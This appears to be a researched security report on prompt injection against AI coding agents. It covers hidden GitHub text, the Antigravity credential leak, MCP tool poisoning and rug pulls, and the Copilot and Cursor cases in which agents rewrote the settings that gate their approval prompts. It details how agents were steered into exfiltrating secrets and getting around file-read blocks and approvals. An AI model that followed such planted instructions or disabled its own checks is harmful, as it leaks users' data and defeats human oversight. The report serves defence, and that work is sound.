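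A person can't notice hidden instructions before the agent reads them, so a team that relies on people to review its rules files also needs software that detects hidden characters. Checks on what the agent does, such as approval prompts and reviews of the code it writes, can still work because they don't depend on seeing the instructions.

A human reader may have had little chance of noticing the instructions anyway. None of the 15 people in Kao and colleagues' test identified the injected instructions in a README, and Tracebit hid its injection from most readers just by putting it in a long software licence. Hidden text is also risky for the attacker, because a program can find and delete it without judging what it means.

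Visible injections are harder to filter automatically. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for phrases typical of prompt injection. After they excluded some obvious noise, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms, many from people discussing or testing for prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo therefore based their census on hidden text.

### What people hide on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo published the census in November 2026. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June through September 2026, about 95 million. They added about 47.6 million items, including comments, from an incomplete public archive going back to August 2025. They also examined the README files of the two million GitHub repositories with the most stars, which users give to bookmark a repository.

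After the researchers filtered out routine markers from automated tools, 4.9 million of the 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments still contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's own template for new issues or pull requests, which GitHub copies into each one. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

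The manual review found that only 32 of the 1,019 reviewed items the second model had labelled as attacks were attacks. It also found 11 attacks that the model had put in another category.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
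| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A request to leave part of a form for a human |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | An attempt to steal an access token |

An item counted as an attack if it was meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four were in pull requests. Nineteen were meant to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for the attacker's purposes, and eight to falsify the agent's decision, for example by making a triage agent approve an issue.

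Many attackers chose their targets carefully. Twenty-four attacks addressed the particular kind of agent the project ran, and 19 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine cases the attacker used the names of the agent's tools or output fields, which required reading the project's workflow first.

But the total of 43 includes eleven issues that one account filed in its own repositories on a single day, asking any agent that worked on them to star the account's projects. Some of the others may have been security tests, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an injection has worked. Nakibly and Babo counted these six as attacks because such services can also receive real secrets.

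The READMEs of 107 repositories had hidden text aimed at AI. Of these, 105 used HTML comments, one used page styling and one used invisible Unicode. The four attacks came from two original texts, each of which also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. One text contained instructions for language models to buy a particular digital token, and the other contained instructions for coding agents to run a long installation without asking the user to confirm.

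The one message in invisible Unicode asked AI models to praise a contributor's work and keep the request secret, but it was not an attack. The researchers decoded all the other invisible characters they found in READMEs, and nearly all had ordinary uses, such as emoji or Persian spelling. HTML comments probably dominate because they are easy to write and already common.

### What the count leaves out

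Nakibly and Babo didn't examine rules files, so the census doesn't show how rare Pillar's attack is. They searched issues, pull requests and comments only for HTML comments, so it also doesn't show how often attackers use invisible Unicode in issues. They infer from the READMEs that they missed little. But maintainers write READMEs, while outsiders wrote most of the attacks in issues, and the two groups may hide text differently.

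The count also excludes injections in plain view, like the one in an issue's title in the January 2026 attack on Cline.

When the researchers checked again on November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks they had found were intact, one had changed and eight were gone. The account behind the eleven similar issues had removed seven of the eight. Microsoft had deleted the other and was the only targeted project to remove an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the remaining issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent can still read it.

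### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 attacks to five models. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted and could ask to run commands, read files, add labels or post comments. The tools were mocks that only recorded the requests. They then repeated the test with the HTML comments removed, making 430 runs in total (43 × 5 × 2).

These were the results with the hidden text in place:

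| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the models, carried out seven of the eight attacks fully and one partly. It followed four of the eight attempts to falsify a decision, but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures involved triage agents. This matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

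Claude Opus 5.5 resisted about half the attacks by returning no answer, which also left the legitimate task undone. It gave no answer in six runs even after the researchers removed the hidden text, so something in the visible part of those issues apparently stopped it.

The other four models may still be vulnerable despite their zeros, because each gave only one response to each attack. Even if the 43 attacks were independent and typical, a model that fails about 7 percent of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of resisting them all. An attacker can also try many wordings. The researchers judged attacks with several steps on the first step alone, and their instructions to the models only approximated those of the real projects, so an actual deployment could be more or less vulnerable.

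No model followed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was almost guaranteed, because the comments contained the injections and the scoring ignored any action that a model also took without them. Still, the result confirms that a simple filter that removes HTML comments would have stopped every attack in the test, even with the weakest model.

The filter's drawback is that it also deletes the notes projects leave for their own agents. These notes are far more common than attacks, but they also carry a risk, because anyone who can comment can imitate them. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check, although they saw no attack that copied a project's real notes.

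They recommend removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it, and having agents check who wrote a note before acting on it. Maintainers' agents could then still read the visible part of a stranger's bug report, which GitHub's Lockdown mode would block, but they would also read any injection the stranger had written in plain view.

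## A web page the agent fetches: Google Antigravity

Coding agents also read pages from the rest of the web, often to look up documentation. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor showed that a web page could make the agent in Antigravity, Google's code editor, leak a developer's credentials and private code. The agent runs on Google's Gemini models and can read the project's files, run terminal commands and open pages in a browser.

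### From the guide to the leak

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a developer who gives the agent the address of an online guide and asks for help connecting an application to a new feature of Oracle's business software. Halfway down, the guide contains instructions in one-point type, too small for a person to notice. Willison (2025), under the same title, quotes a condensed version of these instructions, which presents the data theft as a tool for visualising the project's code.

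The agent treated this as part of its task. It collected samples of the code and tried to read the project's credentials from a file called .env. Antigravity's file reader blocked the attempt because, by default, it can't open files that Git is set to ignore. Developers routinely have Git ignore .env to keep passwords out of shared repositories. The agent then read the file with a terminal command, which the restriction didn't cover. Microsoft found the reverse gap in Claude Code Action, where Anthropic had restricted the shell but not the file reader.

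Finally, the agent put the credentials and code into a web address and started a second agent to open it in the browser. The address belonged to a public service that records incoming requests, so the attacker could read the data in the log.

### The default settings

Antigravity recommends a group of settings during first setup, and PromptArmor's researchers accepted them by clicking "next". One setting let the model decide when a person should review its plans, and another let it decide when a terminal command needed approval. Antigravity recommended these permissive settings, whereas the owner in the GitHub MCP case had to choose "Always Allow".

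This arrangement is weak because the model deciding whether to ask has already read the attacker's text. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* compares the arrangement to rolling dice. Models often refused to download and run a stranger's script, but the researcher found ways around refusals by both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Antigravity.

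A third default limited the browser agent to a list of approved websites. This should have blocked the leak, but Google's list included the request-recording service. The Claude Code flaw CVE-2026-54316 involved a similar oversight, since outsiders could see download counts on an approved site. A list of approved sites prevents leaks only if outsiders can't observe the requests those sites receive.

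The attack also worked only if the user had set up the browser tools, one of Antigravity's main features. Without them this route would have been blocked, but PromptArmor found three other ways to leak data that didn't need them. Embrace The Red describes two such leaks, one through a tool that fetched web addresses without asking and the other through images displayed in the chat.

Antigravity has also had a sandbox for terminal commands. According to Google's documentation, as quoted on the personal website DeepakNess, it was off by default and worked only on macOS. By that site's interpretation, the sandbox protected files outside the project's folder, so it might not have protected a credentials file inside the folder.

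### What the user did

The victim, a developer, made a routine request, giving the agent the address of a page and asking for help using it. The attack also required the developer to have accepted the recommended settings and set up the browser tools, but they could have done both long before the page existed. PromptArmor describes no further approval by the developer.

Looking at the guide first would not have helped the developer much, because it looked ordinary. The model also had a harder task than if it had been asked for a summary, because it had to follow the guide's integration steps without following the attacker's.

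The developer could have stopped the agent if they had been watching. But Antigravity's Agent Manager is designed for running several agents at once and checking on them occasionally, so PromptArmor considers it very plausible that nobody would be watching.

*Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes a second attack on Antigravity, in which the user gave the agent a link and told it to do what the page said. This time the agent asked for permission and the user approved, but the agent had described the theft as a harmless debugging step and shown neither the command nor the destination. This user took a larger risk than PromptArmor's by telling the agent to obey a stranger's page. Still, an approval prompt is of little use if the model that writes it has read the injection.

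### Google's response

Google warned new Antigravity users about the risk of data leaks. PromptArmor concluded that Google already knew about the problem, and it published the attack without reporting it to Google first. PromptArmor considers the warning inadequate because Google encourages people to run agents unsupervised and can't expect users to check every action or keep sensitive data away from the editor.

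Other researchers did report similar problems. Google told one of them that the behaviour was expected, a known issue and out of scope for its programme, according to AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025). Embrace The Red reports that Google began listing known issues publicly once reports arrived, and that Google said it was working on fixes. Some of the flaws were older than Antigravity, which Google had based on code licensed from its rival Windsurf. Embrace The Red had reported those flaws to Windsurf in May 2025.

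Google has since fixed at least one other serious flaw. CyberScoop reports that Pillar Security found a way to run an attacker's code even in Antigravity's Secure Mode, using instructions that could arrive in a file or in web content. Pillar reported the flaw on January 6, 2026, and Google fixed it on February 28 and paid a bounty. A reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* describes further changes in version 2.1.1, released on June 22. With strict mode on, the agent must now ask before it accesses certain sensitive folders.

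It is unclear whether Google blocked the exact route that PromptArmor used. Odson and Morris's attack, published five days before version 2.1.1, leaked the data through an image displayed in the chat. Embrace The Red had described that kind of leak seven months earlier, so Google was probably slow to fix it.

### Who chose the page?

In both Antigravity attacks, the user named the page. But users also routinely ask a question and leave the agent to search the web and choose which pages to open. In that case, the user hasn't chosen a site and has no chance to look at the page first. The attacker has to get the page into the agent's search results, but doesn't have to bring it to a person's attention.

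Neither Antigravity demonstration tested a page that the agent had chosen. The closest disclosed examples are injections written for AI search systems, which select their own sources. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a website that impersonated a popular betting brand, with footer text presenting the site as the only one to trust. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 540 pages on a single website with instructions for AI systems to treat those pages as the authoritative source and distrust all others.

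These injections were meant to distort a recommendation, not to act on anyone's computer. Neither report shows that the injections changed a real search service's answers.

Sometimes the attacker chooses the page the agent reads. An automated ad reviewer has to read what advertisers submit, much as Cline's triage agent had to read every new issue. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working ad-review system.

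### A page without an audience, and without a fixed text

Anyone can publish a web page without an account on the victim's platform or a maintainer's approval, but a new page has no readers. Maintainers have a reason to read issues, and people who clone a project have a reason to read its README, whereas an attacker with a malicious guide has to wait for somebody's agent to visit it. PromptArmor's demonstration begins after the developer has found the guide, so it doesn't show how often developers would find one.

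Posting an injection on somebody else's site can expose it to an existing audience. Khodayari and colleagues found 220 injections in comments and other user posts, and another 2,124 in material that outsiders had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements.

A web page can also change after a developer checks it, so the agent may not receive the same text. A cloned repository stays the same until the user updates it, and Git records what changed. But a website's owner can replace a page at any time, and can send one version to people and another to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their survey would miss pages that do this. Some of the hidden text in the scam advertisement that Unit 42 found was assembled in the browser after a delay, so a scanner that had already finished could miss it.

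Some injections on ordinary pages disappear within months, but many are long-lived. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about three months after the original crawl, 34 percent of the injections in visible or hidden HTML elements were gone, in some cases because a job listing had closed. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year before the crawl, 66 percent already contained an injection at that time.

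### What people plant on the open web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about the subject, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387.

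The Common Crawl figure comes to about ten injections per million addresses. Nakibly and Babo found 16 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI per million items on GitHub, though they searched for text that was hidden rather than for particular phrases.

| Purpose | Injections | Websites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | A request for random numbers instead of an answer |
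| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | A ban on using the page to train a model |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | 245 | A request to include a telltale phrase in a job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | An order to drop the current task, with no evident aim |
| Manipulating reputations | 1,521 | 139 | A request for a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | A request for the system prompt |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because an injection could have several purposes. Many of the injections are attempts by website owners to resist AI systems that copy their pages. Site owners added 78.4 percent of the injections, and 54 standard wordings accounted for 95 percent.

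A defensive injection can try to trigger much the same action as an attack. Khodayari and colleagues counted 598 traps for bots, some of which contain instructions for an agent to contact an outside address so that the site's owner can detect the agent. PromptArmor's attack also ended with a request to an outside address, but that request contained stolen credentials. Unit 42's article opens with an instruction for AI agents not to follow the malicious commands it discusses.

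About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Many of these may never reach a coding agent, because a tool that extracts only a page's text would discard them.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats and asking for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs with plain text and 1.1 percent with the page's HTML. The smallest models reached 8.0 percent on plain text. Converting the page to plain text kept the hidden words but removed the formatting that showed they were hidden. The HTML result is partly misleading, since the model produced no usable answer in 20.3 percent of those runs, usually because the page was too long.

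In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the experiment measures changes to a summary, not actions on a machine.

### How many were aimed at agents with local tools?

Very few of the injections in these surveys would make sense only to an agent that can run commands. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the intended targets into five groups, none of them specific to coding agents: data scrapers, search engines, customer-support agents, recruitment systems and agents that carry out tasks on websites. The closest match is a set of 157 injections on 24 websites, about 1 percent of the total, that contained shell or database commands, but the researchers list customer-support agents as their target.

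Unit 42 classified 14.2 percent of the attacker aims it recorded as data destruction, but did not publish counts. Of its twelve numbered examples, one contained an instruction to delete a database, and another contained commands to erase a computer's files and crash it, which would require local tool access. The second example also included a demand that AI systems stop collecting the site's data, so its author was probably trying to punish scrapers rather than attack developers.

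Google's threat intelligence team found a number of websites that tried to vandalise the machine of anyone using an AI assistant, according to Shamelessly Plugged's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026), which quotes Google's findings. In Google's example, the commands would have tried to delete all the user's files. Google thought that injection unlikely to succeed, and attributed most of what it found to individual website authors running experiments or pranks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the search concentrated on static websites, such as blogs and forums, and left out social media. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

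These surveys could easily miss an attack like PromptArmor's, which offered the agent a useful tool in a guide the developer had asked it to use. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions, and 99 percent of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task in this way.

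## The description of a tool: the WhatsApp demonstration

A tool description reaches the model as soon as the agent connects to an MCP server, and it can steer the agent even if the agent never uses the tool. An injection on a web page, by contrast, has no effect until an agent visits the page.

When the agent's program connects to a server, it adds the server's whole list of tools to the model's context. The list includes each tool's name, its description and a schema that defines the inputs it accepts. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the protocol does not limit the length or content of a description.

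A malicious description can therefore be in the context before the user types the first request. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls this "line jumping" because the text reaches the model before the approval prompts meant to control what a server can do.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, the vendor documents that give MCP descriptions no authority rank tool definitions from the agent's own developer near the top. The model receives both as tool definitions, so the ranking is probably hard to apply.

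### From a sum to a chat history

Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem in April 2025, a month before its attack through GitHub's server. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool description that the model receives but the user typically doesn't see.

The researchers first connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read a private login key and a file of credentials for other servers, and to pass both to the tool along with the numbers. The agent did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full inputs, so the user couldn't see the key.

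In a second test, Invariant Labs also connected Cursor to a trusted email server. The number-adding tool's description now contained a false rule about how to send email. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing", because one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tools.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days after the first post, applied shadowing to private messages. The agent was connected to two servers, a trusted one that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages and a malicious one that offered a fact of the day. The malicious server's tool description contained instructions to send outgoing messages to the attacker's number and to include the user's chat history.

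The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool. It used only the trusted server, which worked correctly, and sent the stolen chats out through WhatsApp. Running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the harm came from the tool's description, not the server's code.

### What the user did

The user installed and approved the malicious server once. After that, the attack required no further interaction with the server, because the agent reloaded its description in each new session.

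The leak could happen only if the agent had already listed the user's chats in the session and the user then asked it to send a message and confirmed the call. This would probably happen sooner or later in ordinary use of an agent connected to WhatsApp, so the attacker could wait.

The user could have stopped the attack at the confirmation dialog, but the dialog made the attack hard to notice. It showed the recipient only as a phone number, which means little to someone who relies on a contact list. The message looked like a short greeting because the stolen chats were far to the right, where the user would have had to scroll to see them. To prevent such leaks, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before calling it. Displaying the whole message would have given this user a much better chance of stopping the attack.

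Invariant Labs also leaked the user's contacts without a malicious server. The researchers sent a WhatsApp message containing injected instructions, which the trusted server returned to the agent, much as GitHub's server returned a stranger's issue. They found this attack slightly harder and suggest that models may give a tool's output less authority than its description.

### A description that changes after approval

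The fact-of-the-day server had a harmless description when the user installed it, so even someone who read the description carefully would have had no reason to object. The server switched to a malicious description the second time it started.

Invariant Labs calls such a change a "rug pull". Some programs showed users the description when they added a server, but did not tell them when the description changed. The users' approval therefore carried over to text they had never seen.

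The specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time and recommends that servers notify the agent's program when the list changes. A current draft also forbids servers from varying the list between connections or as a side effect of other requests. These rules help honest servers behave predictably, but an attacker can ignore them.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to the maintainers of an MCP software development kit, who replied that the protection was review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls". The maintainers are right about the notification, but the WhatsApp dialog shows that review may achieve little when the program hides most of the call.

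Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the agent's program stores a fingerprint of each description at approval and checks it before later use. Pinning would have exposed the switch on the second launch. It would not stop a description that was malicious from the start, and legitimate updates would also fail the check and trigger questions. In July 2026, none of the twelve agent-building options that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compared descriptions in this way.

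### MCPoison: a changed command under an approved name

Cursor had a similar weakness in how it remembered approvals, but it involved a command rather than a description. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) call this weakness "MCPoison" in *CVE-2025-54136*.

Cursor asked the user to approve an MCP server the first time it appeared in a project's configuration. It recorded the approval under the server's name, not the command that started the server. An attacker who could change a shared repository could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor then ran the new command without asking each time the colleague opened the project.

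The researchers reported the flaw on July 16, 2025. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on July 29. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. The CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 and includes an August 4 assessment that recorded no exploitation.

Both attacks exploit an approval that stays valid after the approved item changes. But in MCPoison, Cursor's program ran the command itself, so the attack didn't depend on a model following injected instructions. The flaw was in the approval record, and Cursor could fix it completely by comparing the whole entry instead of just the name. A complete record of approved descriptions would catch a change like the WhatsApp server's, but the model could still follow instructions in a bad description that the user had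 approved without reading.

Another difference is that the WhatsApp attacker had to get someone to install a server, while the MCPoison attacker needed permission to change a project the victim already worked on.

### How often do poisoned descriptions work?

Invariant Labs showed that the attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they succeeded. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark to measure this, *MCPTox*, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models and checked them by hand. Each case added a poisoned description to a server's genuine tools and gave the model an innocent request.

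An attack counted as successful if the model wrote a call that would make a genuine tool cause the harm. The benchmark did not execute the call, so it measured whether models complied, not whether any data left a machine.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5 percent of valid responses on average. The highest rate was 72.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused outright, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3 percent of cases. Attacks that altered the inputs of a tool call the user wanted, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, succeeded 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for attacks that added a separate harmful call to a related task.

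A description also seems to need different wording from other carriers. When Wang and colleagues moved injections from an older benchmark of tool outputs into descriptions, almost none worked. They think a fresh tool result stands out to the model, whereas a description is one fixed entry among many. Invariant Labs had the impression that descriptions were the easier route, but it adapted its text to each carrier, so the two results don't conflict.

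Shaikh and Montaruli ran the newest comparable study in July 2026 and published it in November. They tested 18 models with eleven frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and with OpenAI's programming interface alone. These 12 setups, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios made 9,720 combinations. Unlike MCPTox, the study let the agents' tool calls run. Each agent had a legitimate server that could handle files and web requests, a malicious server, a folder with a planted secret, and a mock attacker's address that could receive the secret.

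Attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of the runs that produced a verdict, and in 27.2 percent of those in the main category, direct tool poisoning. The model made an enormous difference:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

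The attacks counted as successful did different amounts of harm. The mock attacker received the planted secret in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, or about 2.8 percent of all runs with a verdict. In another 487, it received a request without the secret. In 1,067 more, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and sent nothing on. A real hostile server could have kept anything the agent included in those calls, so secrets would probably leak in more than 2.8 percent of runs but fewer than the 22.9 percent counted as successful.

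Shaikh and Montaruli suggest comparing their highest rate, 49.7 percent, with the 72.8 percent in MCPTox, but the difference is weak evidence that models in general have improved. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which complied in 70.9 percent of cases in MCPTox and only 3.6 percent in theirs. Better training can't easily explain such a large gap in what is nominally the same model, so much of it probably comes from how the tests were designed.

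The comparisons within each study are more reliable. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Turning on step-by-step reasoning did raise the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, from 14.0 to 41.8 percent in the smallest, but larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. In the 2026 study, Anthropic's newer models were much more resistant than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are. However, the scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training.

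The frameworks made much less difference. Nine of the twelve set-ups had overall rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent, and none deliberately checked descriptions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 percent, because it rejected any server that reused another tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6 percent, mainly because it rarely completed the outgoing call.

Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine merely mentioned another tool by name, which harmless descriptions often do to help the model choose between tools. A scanner strict enough to catch every case of shadowing would block many useful descriptions.

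### Malicious descriptions outside the laboratory

Criminals have put injected tool descriptions into real malware. In February 2026 the security company Socket found SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that spread through npm packages. According to SC Media, the worm installed a malicious MCP server with three tools, whose descriptions contained instructions for AI agents to steal credentials silently. Endor Labs lists Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue among the targets, and reports that all known malicious packages are gone from npm.

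The victim of that worm installed an ordinary-looking package, not a tool server. The worm's code was already running on the machine before an agent could read the descriptions, and it could steal credentials without using a model. The worm is therefore evidence that attackers consider poisoned descriptions useful, but not that the descriptions caused the thefts.

Deadbugz, a campaign that Pillar Security reported in August 2026, comes closer to the WhatsApp demonstration. A GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests to promote an MCP server. Seventeen of them would have added a connection to a remote MCP server, which the researchers observed presenting harmless tool information at first and malicious information later. Four others would have set up a local script whose code could do harm.

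When Pillar Security reviewed the pull requests, maintainers had closed 19 without merging them and four were still open. A maintainer could still have copied the changes by hand. Deadbugz is thus a documented attempt to use a changing tool description against real projects, with no documented victim.

### Is someone who installs a hostile server already compromised?

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that its documentation treats such servers as trusted. deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, expects users to vet servers as they would any outside service, though it promised to explain the risk more clearly.

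The objection is largely right for a local server. The server's code can read a login key directly, so its author gains little by persuading a model to fetch the key. The objection applies to Invariant Labs' adding tool if the tool runs on the user's computer without a sandbox.

A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, so its code cannot read the user's files. A remote server for train times would normally learn only the journeys the user asked about, which is all the user agreed to share. But a malicious tool description could get an agent with local tool access to read a password and send it to the server. Much the same is true of a local server in a strict sandbox, because the sandbox keeps the server's code away from the files but doesn't stop the agent from reading its description.

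The specification is consistent with both views. Its November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) advises treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted "unless obtained from a trusted server". If installing a server is enough to make it trusted, as Microsoft's answer implies, this advice does not protect users who have installed a hostile one.

The objection also assumes that the server was hostile when the user installed it. A user may have vetted an honest server whose operator later sells it or loses control of it. Whoever takes over a local server usually has to get an update onto the user's machine, and that update can contain harmful code as well as a harmful description. The operator of a remote server can change the description for every user at once, without anyone installing anything.

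## One kind of flaw, many carriers: GitHub Copilot and Cursor

Instructions planted in tool descriptions, READMEs or web pages can all exploit the same flaw in an agent's program once the model follows them. Two disclosures from August 2025, one about GitHub Copilot and one about Cursor, described agents that could rewrite the settings meant to restrain them. The victim's own agent wrote the settings file in these two cases, whereas in the Claude Code cases an attacker wrote it before the victim opened the project.

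### Copilot and its approval prompts

Johann Rehberger, who publishes his research on the blog Embrace The Red, noticed that Copilot's agent in VS Code could create and change files in the project's folder without asking, and that it saved each change to disk immediately. One of those files held VS Code's settings for the project, and one of the settings turned off every approval prompt. The setting was experimental, but the ordinary version of VS Code included it.

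Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the attack, CVE-2025-53773. The model reads the planted text and changes the setting. VS Code applies the change immediately, which lets the agent run shell commands without asking. In the demonstration, a calculator opened after a developer asked the chat about a source file. Rehberger also got the agent to download malware that gave him remote control of the machine.

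He planted the text in a source file because that was the easiest way to test the attack, and he lists web pages, GitHub issues and tool output as alternatives. A version written in invisible characters also worked, but much less reliably, because models often refused to follow it.

In GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, Stepankin, the GitHub researcher, describes an independent test in which he asked Copilot about an issue he had written. The agent followed the text and changed the command that VS Code used to start the GitHub MCP server. VS Code reloaded its settings, and a calculator opened before he could review the change. The editor offered to keep or undo the edit, but it had already saved the file, so undoing the edit was too late to stop the calculator from opening.

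The victim made only a routine request in both tests. Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and released a fix on August 12. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) also credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzouk. Rehberger writes that the August update fixed the flaw, but the advisory lists a fixed version only for Visual Studio 2022, which is a different program from VS Code.

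VS Code received a broader fix on September 11. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent must now ask before it edits dotfiles (files whose names begin with a dot, which often hold settings), common system folders, or anything outside the project.

### Cursor and its list of tool servers

The Cursor attack, CVE-2025-54135, began with a Slack message. Abu (2025) calls the attack "CurXecute" in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*. Abu works at Aim Labs, the research team of a company that sells protection for AI agents.

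The victim had connected Cursor to an MCP server for Slack. An attacker posted a message in a public Slack channel, and the victim asked the agent to summarise their messages. The agent fetched the attacker's message, followed the instructions in it, and added an entry to the file that lists Cursor's MCP servers. Each entry includes the command that starts the server, and Cursor ran the new command immediately. In the demonstration, the command created an empty file in the victim's home folder, as in the recipe example.

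Abu blames two design choices. Cursor started any newly listed server without asking, and it saved the agent's suggested edits before the user accepted them, so rejecting the edit didn't stop the server from starting.

According to Cursor's own explanation in NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, the editor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing dotfile but not before it created one. The attack would therefore have worked only in a project that didn't yet have a list of MCP servers. Abu mentions no such condition and describes a different copy of the list, in the user's home folder. In both accounts, the user had no chance to stop the command.

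Aim Labs reported the flaw on July 7, 2025, and Cursor's developers had a patch ready the next day. Users got it three weeks later in version 1.3, which was released on July 29, according to The Hacker News (2025). NVD lists 1.3.9 as the first fixed version, so users who stayed on 1.3 could not be sure they were protected.

| | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier in the researcher's demonstration | Source file | Slack message, read through an MCP server |
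| Victim's action | Asking about the file | Asking for a summary of messages |
| What the agent changed | The project's editor settings | The list of MCP servers |
| Reported | June 29, 2025 | July 7, 2025 |
| Fixed | August 12, 2025 | July 29, 2025 |

The victims did much the same thing, though the Cursor flaw received a higher severity score (8.6, against 7.8 for Copilot).

### Why an agent should not write its own rules

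An approval prompt is useful because the program shows it even if an attacker has fooled the model. But if the model can change the file that determines when the prompt appears, a fooled model can remove the prompt.

An edit to a settings file can make the editor run a command, so an agent with permission to make that edit in effect has permission to run commands. Both vendors treated editing project files as less dangerous than running commands. That is usually true, since a developer can undo a bad edit to documentation, for example.

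The operating system alone doesn't prevent this, because the agent uses the developer's account, which is allowed to change the settings. The agent's program, or a sandbox around it, has to distinguish the agent's edits from the developer's.

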